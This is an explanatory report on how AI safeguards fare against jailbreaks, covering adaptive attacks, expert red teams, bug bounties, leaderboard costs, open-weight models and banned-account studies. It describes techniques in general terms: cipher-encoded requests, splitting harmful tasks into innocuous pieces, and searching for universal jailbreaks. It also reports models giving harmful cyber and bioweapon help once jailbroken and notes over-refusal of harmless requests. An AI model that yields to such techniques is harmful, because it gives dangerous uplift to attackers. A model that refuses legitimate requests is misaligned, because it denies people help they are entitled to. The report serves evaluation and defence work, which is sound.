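A static attack stays the same whatever the defence does, while an adaptive attack changes in response to it. A defence can do very well against static attacks and fail completely against adaptive ones. The best-known demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), in which a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original studies had reported attacker success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

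For each defence, the researchers chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work. Their programs repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and used the scores to write better prompts. The researchers checked by hand that the attacks the judge counted as successes had actually worked.

Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Training a model on examples of known attacks did not help much either. One defence of this kind let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones, and another let through every adaptive attack. Of four separate detectors, three let through more than 90% and the fourth 71%. Another defence relied on a hidden check. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the check and 95% when the attacker did.

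People did even better than automated search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, they collectively broke every defence in a subset, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the same subset.

Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, so these results bear less directly on jailbreaks than the paper's reputation suggests. Most of the others targeted prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. Nasr and colleagues also allowed themselves a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much that would cost. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

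Since then, the standard of testing has risen. In May, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) described adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It also recounted how earlier researchers defeated defences that monitor a model's activations. They searched for prompts that produced harmful answers while the activations looked benign. That attack used gradients, which require access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed model could not run it directly. In November, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) presented a new defence and tested it from the start against an attacking model that reads each reply and revises its prompt.

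Published defences have not necessarily become much stronger. In experiments for *Self-Evolving Defense* (September 2026), two adaptive attacks defeated both Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, and a newer defence that looks up safety rules. The paper proposes a defence that keeps learning during use, because attackers learn from every refusal and would otherwise face a defence that never adapts.

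Franco's rates for Anthropic's models are far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached, but the two experiments used different requests, targets and budgets. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that run generic methods, including the tree search Franco used, on a small budget without tailoring them to the defence. By their standard, Franco's figures show what a low-budget, generic attack can do. A well-funded attacker who studied Fable 5's safeguards might do considerably better.

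### What the attacker gets

A judge can correctly call an answer harmful even if its instructions would fail. The human raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, checked whether the model complied and ignored the answer's technical accuracy.

Researchers test accuracy separately. To measure the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, they give it questions with known answers, with and without a jailbreak. If the model normally gets a share A of the questions right, and a share J when jailbroken, the relative loss is:

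1 − J/A

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study from May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, either for bounties or as professional testers. The researchers tested the jailbroken models on five benchmarks of harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. They asked each question in ten ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak and benchmark, as a sensible attacker would.

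Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1% and Opus 4.6 fell from 92.4% to 87.3%. Guessing would get about a quarter of these questions right, so Haiku 4.5 lost a larger share of its real ability than of its score.

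The remaining loss for Opus 4.6 came mostly from a benchmark on planning DNA cloning experiments, where its score dropped from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, it lost only about 3.5% on average. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. An attacker who can jailbreak the newest model may therefore get better help from it than from an older model that needs no jailbreak.

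The main reason seems to be that 19 of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher, which the model has to decode before it can answer. Weaker models often fail to decode it, while stronger ones can and still have enough ability left to answer the question. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce performance more, and performance fell further on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the benchmark that needed the least reasoning.

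Jailbreaks may still greatly reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating to other copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, although one barely reduced it. Zhu and colleagues had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks to this setting, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance. But the agents often lapsed from the cipher into plain text, which a monitor could have caught.

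Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so their small effect on model performance would not help an attacker much today. However, Zhu and colleagues found that an automated attack that Davies and colleagues published in February 2026 got past deployed classifiers on nearly all of a small set of harmful biology requests, with very little loss of performance.

For this reason, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to release, that anyone who breaks the safeguards will get a much weaker model. This was true of Haiku 4.5, but the protection shrinks as models improve, and the attackers best able to evade classifiers may lose hardly any performance. Zhu and colleagues would let developers count the loss as protection only where someone has measured it for the particular model, jailbreak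 and type of task.

In Anthropic's earlier trial, a jailbroken model was no more useful than internet search. That result does not contradict this advice, because a newer model or a better jailbreak might have lost less performance. The benchmark study is limited because it covers only Claude models and assumes that performance on harmless questions predicts performance on dangerous ones.

It also leaves open how much a criminal could do with the 1,282 confirmed answers from Fable 5.1 in Franco's experiment. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier research on older models found a loss of over 90% for attacks in which another model rewrites the request, including tree search and iterative refinement. Rewriting may change the question so much that the answer no longer serves the original purpose. None of the 28 jailbreaks rewrites requests this way, and Franco's judges rated harmfulness, not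 accuracy.

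## Expert red teams and bug bounties

Human attackers still find weaknesses that software misses, as they did in the competition Nasr and colleagues described. Developers therefore also pay or invite experts to attack their models. These tests come closest to directly measuring how long a safeguard holds against a skilled person. But the experts work under different conditions from criminals, which help them in some ways and hinder them in others.

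### How a test works

Expert testers include government staff, employees of small security companies hired for a few days or weeks, and bounty hunters, who are members of the public paid for each flaw they find. AISI is the most prominent government tester. The team it sent to attack OpenAI's biology safeguards had experience in breaking AI systems and knowledge of biosecurity.

Government testers can get far more access than customers. According to OpenAI, AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards during testing so that AISI could probe the others separately. This access saves time because testers can read why the monitor flagged a prompt instead of guessing, as a customer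 would have to. They can also compare a jailbroken answer with a full answer from a model without guardrails, which helps them judge its quality.

Bounty hunters get much less access than expert red teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a bounty the company ran with Gray Swan, a security firm. Participants worked inside Gray Swan's testing platform, where they could write the system prompt, add tools and use other AI models for help.

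Testers also need to define success. For Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks, such as developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic counted a jailbreak that completed only one task as task-specific, not universal. In the bounty, the tested model also had to do all the key intellectual work itself.

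Testers normally report the flaws they find to the developer, which repairs them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says that AISI's jailbreaking team found, reported and helped to fix a number of attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published work on adapting the software industry's practice of vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards.

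Developers can reuse old jailbreaks to test new models. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, then attacked it with the company's latest automated tools. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that set consists mostly of known attacks, the improvement is weaker evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet.

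### From ten minutes to several days

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. For requests about biological misuse, AISI took 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. A publicly known technique still worked on the older system, but the newer one required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

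AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. That comparison is reasonable for someone who wanted to break each system at the time, but it exaggerates how much harder the newer system's weaknesses were to discover, because the ten minutes on the older system were spent finding and applying somebody else's attack, while the seven hours on the newer one included inventing an attack. Davies calls the time taken "a pretty rough metric", and each figure comes from one team attacking one system, so a lucky guess or a wrong turn could have changed it by hours.

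Davies says AISI's attacks have become more sophisticated each time defenders have made progress. If so, rising attack times understate how much protection has improved against criminals who keep using old methods. But Davies thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers, and expects attacks to become more complex.

AISI cautions that these times measure only whether a model complies, not whether its answers are accurate or usable by a novice. In AISI's tests, jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as models without safeguards, so it is mainly unclear whether a novice could act on the answers.

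AISI later tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Today reports that AISI's testers bypassed them in about six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak was universal and produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. Because OpenAI chose the queries, the result can't be explained by requests that the safeguards were never meant to block.

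Fable 5 resisted attack better in some respects. Within a few hours of receiving the final launch version of the model's cyber safeguards, AISI had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI spent about two more days extending the jailbreak to longer tasks, in which Fable 5 sometimes carried out several malicious steps. AISI could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, but was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026.

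Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but they fell well short of that on single questions. AISI's test was too brief to show whether they met that standard on long tasks, which Anthropic considers more important because they make widespread abuse possible. The results also do not show that Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.5. AISI warned against comparing its work on Fable 5 with its other tests, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks.

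### Thousands of hours, few successes

Bounties draw many more total hours of effort. More than 300 people spent a combined estimated 3,700 hours on Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons challenge. Of the four who got past the classifiers on every question, only one used a single, fully universal jailbreak. Nearly all participants failed to finish, so the total is a poor guide to how long a talented attacker would need.

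When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that a bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", ITPro reported. According to the system card, Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts, and participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. The two models used the same classifier but different activation probes. Fable 5 faced only 2,000 submissions, in a separate private competition.

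The table shows the tests of cyber safeguards that Anthropic reported at the launch.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two of the simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | A working attack on a flaw in the Firefox browser |
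| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single questions |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of long tasks |
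| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks |

The unnamed partner asked Fable 5 single questions using thirty published jailbreaks and got no harmful answers. AISI's experts also asked single questions, but within hours they had developed a jailbreak that did get harmful answers. Testing a model with published jailbreaks therefore gives some idea of how well it would resist people who copy them, but a poor idea of how well it would resist experts.

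An expert's method may not work as well when others use it. In February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it said could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days trying to apply it to the Fable 5 safeguards. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. The safeguards may have improved since February, or using the technique well may require its inventors' experience.

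Trajectory Labs did better with a custom approach it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. It took five days to adapt this approach to the launch version, so Anthropic's changes delayed the attack but didn't stop it. A delay of several days would still deter many criminals.

Contracted testers found less in the next model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required an attack on a publicly documented software flaw. The testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it considered usable as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

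Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. One session consisted of finding and repairing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, the kind of strategy that Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory. Six of those ten produced no working attack. The other four did, but only after a weaker model from outside the test supplied the critical steps.

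Such a result would not count under the rules of the Fable 5 bounty, because the tested model has to do all the key intellectual work. A criminal would not care which model did that work. The safety question is whether Fable 5.1 contributed anything the weaker model lacked. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, but it presents this as an expectation, not a test result. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would have been a simple way to check.

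Developers can also change what counts as a jailbreak between releases. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for flaws, which Fable 5's safeguards were designed to block. In another part of its test, Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code files, and Anthropic did not count this as a break. The change may well be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws too, but some of the apparent improvement since June could come from a narrower definition of failure.

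### Testers and criminals

Expert testers probably break most systems faster than criminals would. They have practised on many models, and some can look inside the safeguards. They also don't have to hide, whereas a criminal who sends thousands of suspicious requests risks losing the account. OpenAI, for example, suspended some enforcement for AISI.

But bounty hunters may face worse conditions than criminals. Participants in the Fable 5 bounty had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Many paying customers can do both. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back after a block and split a task into smaller pieces, completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5. It completed 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. Anthropic considers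 the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses. Still, the private bounty had no successes, which probably makes Fable 5 look somewhat safer than it was.

Testers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker would. A bounty hunter who finds nothing usually earns nothing, and the private competition was so hard that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested. Most criminals would also lose patience and try another model, but a state service that wanted one particular capability might continue for months. No published test of Fable 5 or its successors lasted anywhere near that long.

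The best attackers may never enter a bug bounty. Anthropic required participants in the private competition to pass verification, and acknowledges that this limited the number of attempts. Anyone with a criminal record or a false identity has good reason to stay away. Others might choose not to enter because a jailbreak loses its value once the developer learns of it and fixes it. A bounty without winners is therefore good evidence about the people who took part, but weaker evidence about those with the most to gain from a working attack.

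Public claims of jailbreaks have the opposite bias. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such claims can coexist with impressive results in system cards because safeguards are stronger on some subjects than others, as Davies explains. On one model, AISI needed about five hours to get answers about the biological misuse that the developer had worked hardest to prevent, but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Someone who posts a shocking answer may have attacked a subject that the strongest classifiers do not cover. Anthropic has published a list of activities it expects Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block, including penetration testing and gaining unauthorised access, so outsiders can check whether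 a claimed jailbreak produced anything the classifiers were meant to stop.

Developers choose who gets access for expert testing, often write the tasks, and may decide which results count. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The jailbreak tests in the shared system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 came from Anthropic, two contracted companies and Gray Swan. AISI had been one of the most successful testers of Fable 5, so its absence makes it less reassuring that testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5.1.

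AISI appears again in the system card for Fable 5.2, released in November. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) places AISI's testing in the chapter on alignment, which covers how the model behaves rather than how well its safeguards resist attackers.

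## Differences between developers, and open-weight models

Results from different expert tests are hard to compare because the tasks, the time allowed and the testers' access vary. In July 2026, FAR.AI removed most of these differences by running the same attacks on the flagship models of four American companies. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of the attacks, while hundreds succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

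### The same attacks on four models

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than a hundred million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. None of the attacks changed in response to the target's replies.

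The attacks had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests asked for specific technical content without stating a purpose, and the other half made the harmful intent plain. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72. A combination that succeeded on three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain. The experiment took several hundred thousand prompts.

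| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Someone with that expert's experience would need one or two tries on average to find one, while random search would need about 16.

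Automated judges decided which attacks had succeeded, and FAR.AI's staff checked them against 600 answers they had labelled by hand. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks. They missed 23.6% of the successful ones overall and a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of the answers to every biology jailbreak, one that always worked would score only 67%, below the threshold. It is therefore less reassuring that random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. The judges probably miss fewer answers when a jailbreak is strong, since ten of the expert's combinations did pass the biology threshold on an older model, Grok 4.3. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI are less likely to be affected by this error. In a random sample of 200 answers from the earlier Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the staff found no successful jailbreak that the judges had missed.

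### What $58 buys

The $58 is FAR.AI's spending on queries to Grok 4.5 during the random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as the price of an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains, and the random search found none in biology. For cyber requests alone, the average was $24.

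An average over dozens of successes is not quite what an attacker would pay for the first one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost for someone who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works reliably:

c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N/W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests. A share s of combinations does well enough to justify a full test on 103 requests, which is enough to be statistically confident that the jailbreak is universal. The pool contains N combinations, of which W are expected to pass both tests, so the attacker works through N/W of them on average. R raises the estimate when the successful combinations are variants of one idea.

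By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four breakable domains, though it was the cheapest by the simple average. An attacker who skips the quick test would pay up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. The dollar amounts depend on the assumptions, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

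When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues set W to 3 instead, because after N failures one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 in N. The $14,000 would therefore have been higher if FAR.AI had searched longer without success. The same bound applies to biology on Grok 4.5, so the figure doesn't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally strong.

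FAR.AI cautions that its figures cover queries but not the labour of building its toolkit, which they assume the attacker already has. Passing its tests also doesn't show that a model is secure, because FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which work best against strong targets but cost more to run. AISI's experts used adaptive methods and got Fable 5 to answer single cyber questions within hours.

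The test also did not check whether the extracted answers were accurate. Nor did it measure how often each model refused harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that counts both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. The objection is fair, since the test did not measure accuracy or uplift, but the requests came from the domains that developers treat as most dangerous. Anthropic attributed its results to sustained investment in safeguards.

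### Where the differences come from

AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on difficult science questions and how well they withstood attacks from a public competition, with the scores accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can help the attacker, who can converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitor does not understand. Earlier experiments showed that an automated attacker of fixed ability does worse against stronger targets, but human attackers are less limited in this way.

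AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which products and subjects it chooses to protect. FAR.AI's data fit this explanation. The table shows how often each company's system blocked the purely technical requests, sent without any jailbreak, before the model began to answer.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
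|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 81% | 97% | 100% | 81% |
| Chemical | 39% | 3% | 100% | 3% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 81% |

All four companies blocked most biology requests before the model answered, and biology is the one domain where random search failed on every model. Google and SpaceXAI blocked no cyber requests at that stage, and both companies' models had universal cyber jailbreaks. Early blocking can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood the attacks on explosives, where OpenAI rarely blocked requests early. The model's trained refusals or later checks must have stopped those attacks.

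Developers' channels for outside reports differ along the same lines. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Adam Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave heads FAR.AI and has a stake in better channels, but his claim is easy to check.

How well a model resists attack depends on its settings as well as its developer. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports attacks on 15 closed models, with success rates over several turns of conversation ranging from 8% to 88%. For one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. Customers of a product built on that model might not know which setting it used. The best models also did worse over several turns. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 2% of single prompts and 11% of conversations, and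 attacks on GPT-5.4 in 3% and 25%.

Models that resist universal jailbreaks in biology can still give away some dangerous information. Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, and no model resisted completely (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). Getting one answer through conversation is easier than finding a fixed attack that works on three quarters of 72 requests. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*). Four tests across two scenarios are too few to rank the companies, but they show that a strong result in one set of domains may not carry over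 to others.

### How quickly a ranking goes out of date

A developer can change a hosted model's safeguards at any time, including when it releases a new version. The security vendor F5 Labs gives models a monthly security score on which higher is better. In August 2026, its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* gave Grok 4.5 a score of 45, the lowest on its board, and gave its less capable predecessor, Grok 4.3, a 70. In a later table, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High scores 93 and ranks third. If that improvement is real, a company with weak safeguards can catch up within months. The scores are not very stable, though. F5 Labs (2026) had given Grok 4.3 a 16 just a month before giving it a 70.

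More recent tests still show differences between developers, but the gap for Google is smaller. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, it is 2.9% and 6.2%. In Gray Swan's November competition, which covered 24 models, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are for single attempts, so they don't measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

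Developers also adjust safeguards without releasing a new model. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, repeatedly sends the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that most models behaved steadily over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. A test result is therefore limited evidence of how the same product will behave months later.

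### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model cannot make such adjustments to copies that people have already downloaded. Users can switch off the model's filters and, as AISI notes, cheaply remove its trained refusals. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer can fix it only in the next version, and the old version stays in circulation. In a talk in December 2025, Davies said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

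Closed models lose part of their advantage when a company lets customers retrain them. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were as easy to remove this way as those of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. The strength of safeguards therefore depends partly on how much control over the model the developer gives up, and developers who publish the weights give up all of it.

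The loss of the outer layers matters because the model itself may refuse very little. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of the model with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, while every variant with full safeguards refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. A company that published weights like those of the early variant would have released a model with almost no protection on this subject, and could not have corrected the mistake.

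Attackers often don't need to retrain an open-weight model to get past its safeguards. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged, including through DeepSeek's own hosted service. DeepSeek could have trained the new model against this known attack and filtered its hosted service, so releasing the weights doesn't excuse the failure.

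*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) reports that FAR.AI got harmful help from Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% with an attack that reuses the same short text every time. A test using only direct requests would have placed this model alongside the best-defended ones.

FAR.AI's own work shows how useful open-weight models are to someone whom other models refuse. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the harmful requests for its comparison and the marking schemes for the answers. It used three open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused.

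Some researchers are trying to make open-weight models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the models never learn it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. AISI reports early evidence that filtering the data can keep out harmful capabilities while preserving harmless ones, but considers it unclear how precise and effective the method is. It looks more promising for biology, where some dangerous knowledge is found in a fairly narrow literature, than for cyberattacks, which use the same skills as ordinary programming. An attacker could still give the model the missing documents or train it on them.

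### The weakest model that is good enough

An attacker refused by one model can try others, so the barrier to any task is the lowest cost of breaking a model that can do it. In July 2026, an attacker who could not get past Fable 5's safeguards could break Grok 4.5's for the price of a restaurant meal, so better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have kept that attacker from getting help with any cyberattack within Grok's capabilities.

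Safeguards matter for tasks that only the best models can manage, such as the browser attack that GPT-6 Astra developed on its own. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but most attackers cannot yet use it. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare. The buffer always ends, because the cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling and eventually somebody releases one without good safeguards.

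AISI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by four months on a general index of capability and by up to eight months on the length of tasks they can complete, using data up to the third quarter of 2025. It also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can handle doubles about every eight months. Together, these figures imply that attackers using the best open model face a modest handicap, since they could automate tasks 50% to 70% as long as those the best closed model could manage.

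Newer comparisons are rough and don't agree. In July 2026, F5 Labs placed the freely available GLM-5.2 within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 in capability but gave it a security score of only 47. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026), a web software project, published a small coding benchmark on which GLM-5.2 scored 67%, Opus 4.8 79% and Fable 5.1 92%. How far open-weight models lag seems to depend heavily on the task, and general benchmarks may understate the gap for the long, difficult work that serious attacks require.

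The lag of open-weight models also overstates how much time defenders have in some domains, because attackers can use poorly defended closed models too. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were their companies' flagships when FAR.AI broke their safeguards, so the delay may have been close to zero for any cyberattack task those models could do. Less than three months after Fable 5's release, Kimi K3 matched its score of 90% on the Rails benchmark, and Kimi K3's successor is the model that complied with 99.4% of harmful requests.

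In biology, the closed models were better defended, so the buffer depends more on open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a few months helps defenders less there than in software, because software companies can find and fix many flaws in that time, especially with early access to the strongest models, while developing vaccines and building stockpiles usually takes much longer.

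## A year of banned accounts

Criminals went on using Claude even though other models were easier to break. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers rated 33.5% of the accounts from the first six months as medium risk or higher, and 56.1% of those from the second six months. They conclude that attackers' use of AI is becoming more dangerous. The study is a useful record of what these accounts did, but weaker evidence that criminals changed this quickly.

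### From account to risk score

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its Threat Intelligence team, which also follows leads from outside partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts for cyber activity, but Guru and colleagues kept only the 832 with enough detail to show which techniques the user used.

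Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity, extracted the methods and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that security teams use as a common vocabulary. It groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. The 13,873 actions they recorded, about 17 per account, covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Each action is something the user did or sought with Claude's help, whether or not the attack succeeded.

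Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100:

score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers how clear the user's malicious intent was, how skilled they seemed, how they tried to avoid detection and what investigators knew about them from other intelligence. Vulnerability covers how far the model could enable the harm, and through which interface. Programming interfaces and coding agents score highest here because they can automate actions. Impact covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

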